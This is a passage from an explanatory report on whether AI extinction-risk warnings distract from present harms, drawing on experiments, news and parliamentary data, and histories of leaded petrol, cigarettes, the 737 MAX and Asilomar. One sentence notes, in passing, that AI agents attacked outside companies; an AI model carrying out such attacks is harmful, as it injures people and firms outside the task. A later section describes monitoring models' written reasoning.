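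*Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States* (Shaimaa and Bialous, 2023) explains that problems compete with one another, and so do different descriptions of the same problem. Extinction and discrimination could compete in either way. Both can get attention if editors and officials see them as two problems, but if they see them as rival accounts of what is wrong with AI, one may become the standard account and push the other out.

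In the model, attention in one arena can also increase attention in another, which is the opposite of distraction. A front-page story about extinction might lead a parliamentary committee to hold hearings on AI, where members ask about hiring software. The model therefore explains how distraction could happen but does not predict that it will.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of the idea that attention to one threat displaces attention to others. Smith and colleagues compared attention to other diseases in 2019 and 2020 in five arenas, including news media, scientific research and international aid. Attention to HIV/AIDS, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease fell by up to 21 per cent in some cases and rose by up to 41 per cent in others, so the pandemic did not consistently displace them. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK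 climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents before and during the pandemic and found little sign that they had become less concerned about the climate.

But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's worries, also reports some evidence that online discussion of climate change and attention to news about it fell during the pandemic. People may stay worried about a problem while reading and talking about it less. A survey that measures only worry would miss the change.

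### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that directly tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

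Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. They realised that this "capability" question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

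The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if no effect were real, three or four of them would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent standard by chance, so the table gives their adjusted P values.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
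| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks also went up, although only the Study 1 estimate is statistically convincing. If anything, frightening stories about AI seem to make people slightly more worried about AI in general.

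The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2. It is small on a ten-point scale, but critics predicted it, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3, which had a larger sample and asked people to rate every statement instead of one picked at random, found a slight rise. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 for that rise implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. This is consistent with a small distraction effect, but not with one as large as Study 2 suggested.

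People also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about the same if they happened, which is odd, since one of them could end humanity. But people can't use a scale that stops at ten to show that they think one outcome is millions of times worse than another, so the impact ratings are weak evidence of how they would weigh the two.

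The experiment also removes much of the competition that Hilgartner and Bosk described. Participants were asked about each risk and could rate them all highly. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about a faulty benefits system, and readers who never see the second story have no survey question to remind them of the problem. The experiment also can't show the effect of hearing the same warnings for three years, because participants read five headlines in one sitting. The last study took place in June 2024, two years before AI agents attacked outside companies and made part of the catastrophic scenario less speculative.

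In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but not as an answer about institutions' agendas, funding or regulation. Arvind Narayanan went further, saying he had been wrong to make the distraction argument. He thought advocates of AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, even though they seldom wanted to cooperate.

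### Jobs and children before extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 test to find which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The test used three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and asked which was most compelling and which was least.

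Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, so the poor result doesn't apply equally to everything people call catastrophic.

Extinction should have done much better if drama decided which problems get attention. The result suggests that talk of extinction would not easily distract Americans from concerns about their jobs. But Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test whether hearing about extinction weakens a later message about jobs, which is what the distraction claim requires. The method also measures only the messages' relative strength, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to act.

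Three messages is a small sample for a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt reality, pulled down the score for the whole mental health theme, and without it the average was about neutral. The survey also recorded only what respondents said would move them. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore lead to fewer petitions than its score suggests.

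Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-author Jai Bhambra works at the campaign agency Blue State. Their work gives them a practical reason to find out which messages are effective, but they also had a strategy for the study to support. They want campaigns to start with jobs, children and relationships, then use the public pressure to win safety tests and audits that would also guard against catastrophe. In their plan, concern about present harms would draw attention to catastrophic risk, the reverse of what critics fear. They admit that such a campaign could win age limits for chatbots and go no further.

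Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, while those for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. They acknowledge that search data are volatile, but in this case a present harm seems to have raised more interest in regulation than any warning of extinction did.

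### Newspapers and legislatures

News coverage gives a rough upper limit on how much talk of catastrophe could have distracted the press from other harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In North America, existential risks made up 6.7 per cent of these impacts and societal risks made up 50.9 per cent. In Europe, existential risks made up 9.0 per cent. Even if every North American mention of existential risk had replaced a mention of another harm, the other harms would have lost only 6.7 per cent of their coverage.

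That limit applies to the amount of coverage, not its prominence. One front-page story about extinction may matter more to a minister than ten articles about hiring software on the inside pages. The researchers also retrieved only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, so their sample may underrepresent the newspapers that officials read most.

Opinion writing in Sweden shows a similar pattern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found more emphasis on short-term risks after the release of ChatGPT, and little discussion of long-term ones, particularly in articles by politicians. Since few people mentioned extinction, it is unlikely to have crowded out other subjects. However, the largest AI companies are based elsewhere, and the debate in Washington or London could be different.

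*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), an analysis of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1 per cent of what members said about threats. But when members discussed regulation, the leading topic, at 36.1 per cent, was copyright and protection for the media and creative workers, ahead of software that manages employees. Because the study covers only work, it can't show whether talk of extinction displaced other concerns. It does suggest that present harms compete with one another, and that warehouse workers' complaints may get less attention than publishers' complaints.

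The evidence about legislation is mostly examples. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These cases show that politicians can deal with present harms while people around them talk about extinction, but not how many more rules on discrimination there would have been without that talk. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

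The Bletchley summit is the best example on the other side, since the British government deliberately left bias and job losses to other forums. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits put warming ahead of local air pollution. That may justify the choice, but the time spent on catastrophe was still unavailable for present harms. Hilgartner and Bosk's model would predict displacement there, because a two-day meeting has a much smaller carrying capacity than a legislature that passes hundreds of laws a year. Laws on powerful models and laws on harmful uses have since fared unequally in Europe and the United States, but lobbying and changes of government could explain that without distraction.

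### Grants and investment

Displacement is easiest to imagine with money, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. Smith and colleagues cite research that found that, in the mid-2000s, growing funding for HIV/AIDS displaced aid for malaria and for health care more broadly.

The few figures for AI don't show a similar loss. Swoboda and colleagues note that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as concern about extinction grew. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, so its support rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. But the second grant came only three months after the extinction statement, and foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the decision may not reflect any effect of the statement. One funder's grants to one organisation are also weak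 evidence about the whole field.

Critics also claim that talk of all-powerful AI attracts money to the companies causing present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is the simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed researchers.

To test this properly, researchers would need to track the same funders for several years before and after 2023 and find out where any new money for catastrophic risk came from. The critics would be right about a donor who moved it from a programme on algorithmic discrimination. If the donor would otherwise have spent it on malaria nets, the change would have come at the expense of people at risk of malaria rather than work on discrimination.

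## Do industry definitions protect industry? Leaded petrol, cigarettes and the Boeing 737 MAX

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms often add that it benefits AI companies, because companies prefer the definition of risk that costs them least. Manufacturers often get to choose the definition, since they usually know more about a new product than anyone in government. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly get the regulation they want, because a company gains far more from a favourable rule than any one citizen loses.

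An industry doesn't need to capture a regulator if officials already use its definition of the risk. Officials did this with lead in petrol, with cigarettes and with MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The table lists the answers to the four questions for the period before each industry lost control of the definition.

| | Leaded petrol, 1925 to 1970 | Cigarettes, 1953 to 2009 | MCAS, before the crashes |
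|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the hazard? | Scientists paid by the lead industry | Cigarette makers, and Congress in laws on labels and advertising | Boeing |
| In what unit? | Visible cases of lead poisoning | Cases of disease proven to come from smoking | Severity of a software failure |
| Who had to prove what? | Critics had to prove harm | Critics had to prove harm, and later that nicotine was legally a drug | Boeing had to show safety, to a standard set by its own rating |
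| Who could revise it? | No federal agency with clear authority | Congress | Boeing, and the aviation regulator if it looked again |

These cases are useful evidence of how an industry's definition of risk works and what it takes to replace one. They can't show how often such a definition fails, because people remember them for ending in great harm.

### Leaded petrol

General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead in the early 1920s because it stopped engines from knocking. After several workers who made it died of lead poisoning, the US Public Health Service held a conference on 20 May 1925 to consider whether the additive endangered the public. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) recounts the testimony of Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who thought that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise the poisoning in a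 patient who had inhaled the lead. If so, the number of diagnosed cases would stay near zero however much harm the petrol did.

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who worked for the lead industry, offered a different test, which became known as the Kehoe rule. The companies would stop selling leaded petrol only if somebody showed that it actually harmed the public. This left critics to prove harm, so the rule's effect depended on who did the research. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, explain that the industry was the main funder of studies on lead and health and could stop scientists from publishing without its approval. The vast majority of relevant studies until the early 1970s favoured the industry.

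Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested and took this as a sign that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, argued that typical Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people had before industry. If he was right, Kehoe's "normal" subjects had all been contaminated, and comparing them with heavily exposed workers would miss any harm that lead did to both groups. Later research supported this. According to Bridbord and Hanson, scientists couldn't identify the effects of low doses on children until the phase-out had begun, because hardly any children had low doses before then.

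In 1970 Congress let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Bridbord and Hanson drafted the agency's rule on lead. They thought Patterson was probably right but didn't rely on his studies, partly because the industry had attacked them so heavily that using them could have led a court to strike down the rule. For similar reasons they dropped a proposed limit on lead in the air, which depended on a disputed equation linking lead in air to lead in blood. The final rule of 1973 limited the average amount of lead in a gallon of petrol. This is a less direct measure of harm than lead in blood, but inspectors can check it easily.

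Some public health scientists opposed a campaign against leaded petrol because they feared it would draw money and attention away from lead paint, which caused the worst poisoning. The industry cultivated their support. People now make the same complaint about the focus on AI extinction risk, but with leaded petrol the argument about distraction helped the manufacturers.

The companies then sued, arguing that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm and that the EPA had to show that lead from petrol was dangerous by itself. Two of three appeal judges set the rule aside in January 1975. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) summarises their decision as requiring facts showing that the lead added by cars caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full D.C. Circuit reversed the decision by five votes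 to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes unharmed, so a law against endangerment lets the government act before harm occurs.

The second argument, over whether the EPA could count lead from other sources, mattered just as much. Suppose harm begins at 40 micrograms of lead in a given amount of blood, and a child gets 25 from food and paint and 20 from petrol. Neither source would be harmful alone, so a regulator assessing each separately would find both safe, even though the child has 45. The court let the EPA consider the total. The agency still had to show a significant risk, which was a lighter burden than showing actual harm, but the companies did not have to prove that their product was safe.

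Between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, the share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from about 88 per cent to under 2 per cent. *Blood Lead Levels in Children Aged 1–5 Years* (Wheeler and Brown, 2013) found that by 2007–2010 only 2.6 per cent had 5 micrograms or more, though this was still about 535,000 children. Less lead in food and paint contributed, but the fall in blood lead closely matched the fall in the lead in petrol, and studies on six continents found the same pattern.

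It is less clear how much of this the health rule achieved. Mielke thinks lead was removed mainly because it ruined catalytic converters, which new cars needed from 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants. Bridbord and Hanson reply that their rule also covered older cars, and guarded against a new kind of engine that could meet those limits while running on leaded fuel. Both explanations are probably right. The lead industry had held off regulation for 50 years, and it lost when a court lowered the burden of proof at about the time that carmakers needed unleaded petrol.

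The industry's forecasts of the cost were also wrong. Oil and lead companies had warned that as many as 50 refineries might not survive, but only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. Removing lead did, however, cause a problem that neither side had focused on. By the end of the 1990s, MTBE, an additive that replaced lead, had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater (McGarity, *MTBE*, 2019). The Clean Air Act already required the EPA to determine, before banning an additive, that the likely replacement would not endanger health as much.

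### Cigarettes

By the time American cigarette executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953, several studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer. If the executives had demanded evidence, as Kehoe did, people could have produced it. Instead they asked for more research, and the next month they announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would help pay for it. This defence was more durable than Kehoe's because no study removes every doubt, so they could always ask for another.

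It didn't hold off the government completely. The Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, and Congress soon required warnings on packets. But no federal agency could control what went into a cigarette. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was the obvious candidate, because its law covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Smokers plainly used cigarettes for the nicotine, but the makers advertised pleasure and taste, and for decades the FDA accepted that a cigarette sold without health claims was not a drug.

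The dispute therefore depended on what the companies intended. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The FDA then collected company documents showing that manufacturers had known about nicotine's effects and designed cigarettes to deliver it. In 1996 the agency declared nicotine a drug and the cigarette a device for delivering it.

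The Supreme Court rejected this in 2000, by five votes to four. Under the law, the FDA could allow only drugs and devices that were safe for their intended use. The majority reasoned that because the agency had found cigarettes extremely dangerous, it would have to ban them, yet Congress had passed six laws that assumed they would stay on sale. Cigarettes therefore fell outside the FDA's power partly because they were so harmful, and a milder product might have been easier to regulate. Justice Breyer, who wanted expert civil servants to set priorities among risks, wrote in dissent that nicotine fitted the plain words of the law.

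Congress settled the matter in 2009 by creating a new category, the "tobacco product", and giving the FDA authority over it. The law defined the product by what it was made from, so nobody had to prove what the maker intended. New products needed permission before sale, though those already on the market in February 2007 could stay. The FDA could order companies to reduce nicotine but not to eliminate it, and it couldn't ban cigarettes. In 2022, after companies began selling nicotine made without tobacco, Congress widened the definition to include it.

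Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the 2009 law. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder to take customers from the best-known brand. They had a point, but a company's support doesn't prove that a law is weak, because a rule can protect both the public and the largest firm.

About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 21 per cent in 2009, so the smoking rate had halved before the FDA had any power over cigarettes. The narrow definition delayed control of the product itself, but it left many other ways to reduce the harm. Taxes, warnings and bans on smoking indoors did not depend on whether nicotine was classed as a drug.

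### How Boeing rated MCAS

Aircraft makers have long had to show that their products are safe before selling them, as critics of the lead industry would have wanted for lead. But how much proof they need depends on how bad a failure would be. Under American guidance, a "major" failure should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one less than once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one less than once in a billion.

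The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. The MCAS software countered this by moving the tail stabiliser to push the nose down. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would notice the movement within seconds and correct it with a procedure they already knew.

That rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. A sensor that failed once in 200,000 flight hours, for example, would be reliable enough if its failure were rated major, but would fail 5,000 times too often if its failure were rated catastrophic. If MCAS acted only when two such independent sensors agreed, both would have to fail in the same hour, which would happen about once in 40 billion hours. Real sensors are never completely independent, but a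 higher rating would have made it very hard to justify using only one.

Two things should have put the rating in doubt. First, during development Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and the software could activate repeatedly. Boeing kept the rating, and many officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't grasp the importance of the change. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. Second, when Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it did not reproduce a faulty sensor, which would have set off several other cockpit warnings at the same time. American accident investigators criticised this omission, and Indonesian investigators concluded that wrong assumptions about pilots had made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable.

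Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and normally lets the software act only once per event. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and tightened the FAA's control over delegated work.

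The safety targets were strict and official, but Boeing supplied one judgment that determined which target applied. It didn't have to attack the law or pay for doubtful science. Making a manufacturer prove its product is safe therefore does little good if the manufacturer also decides how much proof is needed. Delegating such judgments doesn't always work badly, since the same regulator did it for years in which American airlines were extremely safe. It worked badly here because the rating rested on an untested assumption that few outsiders examined.

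### The tobacco strategy in reverse

AI companies' leaders talk openly about their product killing everyone, which seems the opposite of what all three industries did. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, thinks the result is the same. The cigarette makers asked for more evidence of a harm that was already visible, while AI executives direct attention to one that hasn't happened. He argues that this focus makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. By his account, even the nuclear industry never used this strategy and always played down the danger of its reactors.

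Kayser-Bril bases much of his case on timing. Executives including Elon Musk called for a pause in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and Kayser-Bril says none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

The chronology is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised the March letter, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sign it. The fear is also much older than the companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and MIRI began work 15 years before OpenAI existed. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) notes with some suspicion that the warnings returned just as AI companies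 were about to sell shares, but he accepts that the concern is old and helped motivate many of the founders.

A sincere belief can still be profitable, so the age of a belief doesn't settle whether companies exploit it. The policies they ask for are better evidence. The tobacco strategy aimed to postpone regulation, and no cigarette company campaigned in 1953 for a regulator that could take its brands off the shelves. Amodei's proposed law, by contrast, could keep Anthropic's own models off the market, and his later principles, as Mowshowitz lists them, include mandatory risk assessments and audits. Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* reports that Jakub Pachocki wants safety commitments to become compulsory and to be enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers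 who think they can't safely slow down on their own.

However, a company's lobbying can undermine the proposals in its essays. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who liked OpenAI's suggestions for audits and incident reports. Calvin also pointed to lobbying by OpenAI executives through Leading the Future, a political committee that favours industry-friendly policies. A company that recommends a rule in public and pays to defeat similar ones in legislatures gets credit for caution while giving up little. Its position on particular bills is therefore better evidence of the regulation it wants than its warnings are.

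A costly rule can still help a company, as Philip Morris seems to have calculated. Karpf, who distrusts a slowdown proposed by the company in the lead, notes that Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Slowing every company down could preserve Anthropic's lead, but it could also cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue, and outsiders cannot easily tell which effect is larger.

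The case against the tobacco companies became overwhelming when their internal documents contradicted their public statements. Kayser-Bril has no such documents from AI companies, and he thinks their executives more likely saw that the catastrophic-risk story could help them than met in secret to plan it. His argument does show that companies can benefit from describing AI risk as catastrophic, but a company that was telling the truth about the risk could benefit too.

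### Companies' own thresholds

The comparison with Boeing is closer, because AI companies also rate their own products. They publish frontier safety frameworks, which name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably dangerous without better safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical skills to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers can assess how close a model is to this by having one group of novices carry out the main steps of a simulated attack with the model and another group without it. If 15 per cent succeed with the model and 10 per cent without it, the test has measured the difference fairly well, but the company still makes the value judgment about whether an extra five in a hundred is intolerable.

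When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion, such as the ability to change people's political beliefs, from the categories of risk. The earlier version had tested models for it. The new one tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them.

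There are decent reasons for the change. Persuasion is hard to measure, and its harm usually builds up slowly, through many small effects that society can partly reverse. But Henderson's 1925 warning was about slow harm too. A definition that requires sudden or irreversible harm also excludes much of the damage from false information, which Saeri and colleagues' experts rated among the five most severe risks.

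The same revision said that OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Boeing needed a regulator's approval for its aircraft, but a company that writes its own framework can change the categories or the threshold by publishing a new version, although critics can then see what was removed.

### Perplexity as a limit

Late in 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that rival companies would share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that much of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and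 perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 47 per cent. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50 per cent. Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be. His measure is attractive because it doesn't depend on knowing them, whereas a list of dangerous capabilities covers only those that somebody has thought of.

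Under his proposal, companies would promise not to pass a first limit until they could monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November and said that in September the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models. But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

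A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power. Better methods let a company do more with the same computing power, and lower perplexity would reveal at least part of that gain. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That number was the threshold for general models in the 2023 US executive order, so some of the world's most capable models would have fallen below it.

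Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. His main objection is that loss doesn't capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. A limit based only on loss would treat the two models the same. It would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

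The scores are also hard to compare, as Davidmanheim pointed out on the day the proposal appeared. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The first has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 0.64, so a limit of 0.68 would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but each company would still be testing its models on its own private code. A shared test would need text that no company had trained on, and once companies had seen the text, they could train on it and lower their scores without making better models.

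Kaplan's objections suit Anthropic, which would look closer to the limit than OpenAI in a naive comparison, but outside writers had already made two of them. Four days before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure leaves out at least half the picture, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. In the lead dispute, Kehoe's sponsors could keep a study out of print, whereas OpenAI published enough for outsiders to find the measure's faults within days. Outsiders still can't check the scores because the test code is secret. Kaplan's reply raises the idea of having outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they could check them.

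Perplexity, like lead per gallon, is a stand-in for the actual danger. The limit on lead worked because people breathed less lead when refiners added less, but it did not restrict what refiners used instead to restore the octane. If regulators limited perplexity, companies could compensate with reinforcement learning, which could bring its own dangers, as MTBE did when it replaced lead. The Clean Air Act required regulators to examine the likely replacement before they banned an additive, and a limit on pretraining would need a similar check on any other training that companies used to make up for it.

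## Can experts settle the definition alone? Gene splicing, GM crops and nuclear power

Independent scientists can know a new technology as well as its makers do, and they usually have less money at stake. At a 1975 conference, molecular biologists defined the hazard of gene splicing before it had hurt anyone, and AI researchers have since used that conference as a model. American and European regulators later defined the risk of genetically modified (GM) crops in opposite ways, and American officials tried to express the danger of nuclear reactors as a probability. Each definition made the problem manageable by leaving out questions, some of which had to be addressed later.

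### The hazard as escape

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, joins genes from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford made such a molecule using DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus. Berg planned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but dropped the plan after another biologist raised concerns. In 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked other researchers to postpone certain experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards. Everyone complied, according to *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for MIRI (Grace, 2015).

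The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. In their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 21 of them journalists. The organisers invited scientists who did or planned gene-splicing research, and experts on its hazards. One session covered ethical and legal concerns, but Grace notes that the conference explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers also put off the question of commercial use, warning that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later.

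The remaining danger was that a new organism would escape from the laboratory. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed that researchers plan containment into every experiment and match it to the estimated risk. If one organism would do a thousand times as much harm as another outside the laboratory, its chance of escaping should be a thousand times smaller. Both the harm and the chance of escape were guesses, so the organisers used four broad levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and used bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

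The organisers wanted some experiments postponed, including those that used toxin genes or more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. Volume matters because a biological barrier fails at a certain rate per cell, so larger cultures produce more failures. Later federal guidelines required, for one class of weakened bacteria, that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the spliced DNA outside the laboratory. A dense culture has about a billion cells per millilitre, so a spilled 100-millilitre flask could leave 1,000 such cells, and a spilled ten-litre tank 100,000. Drug companies would need tanks of thousands of litres, so biological barriers were weakest for the commercial uses that the conference had put off.

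The burden of proof was the opposite of the one in Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol. Researchers had to contain an organism even if nobody had shown it was dangerous, and they agreed to start with strict standards and relax them as evidence came in. Most participants supported this, but James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, voted against the final document.

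In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biological research, turned the recommendations into guidelines for anyone it funded. Others followed them voluntarily. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated, and Grace found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on research. The guidelines still exist, and in 2024 the NIH added requirements for gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations.

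The guidelines have lasted, but it is much harder to show that they worked. No spliced organism has caused an epidemic, but that might have been true without the guidelines. Scientists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, which suggests that the danger was smaller than they had feared. The best evidence that the guidelines helped is in ordinary laboratory safety, which Berg counted among the conference's most important results.

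### What Cambridge added

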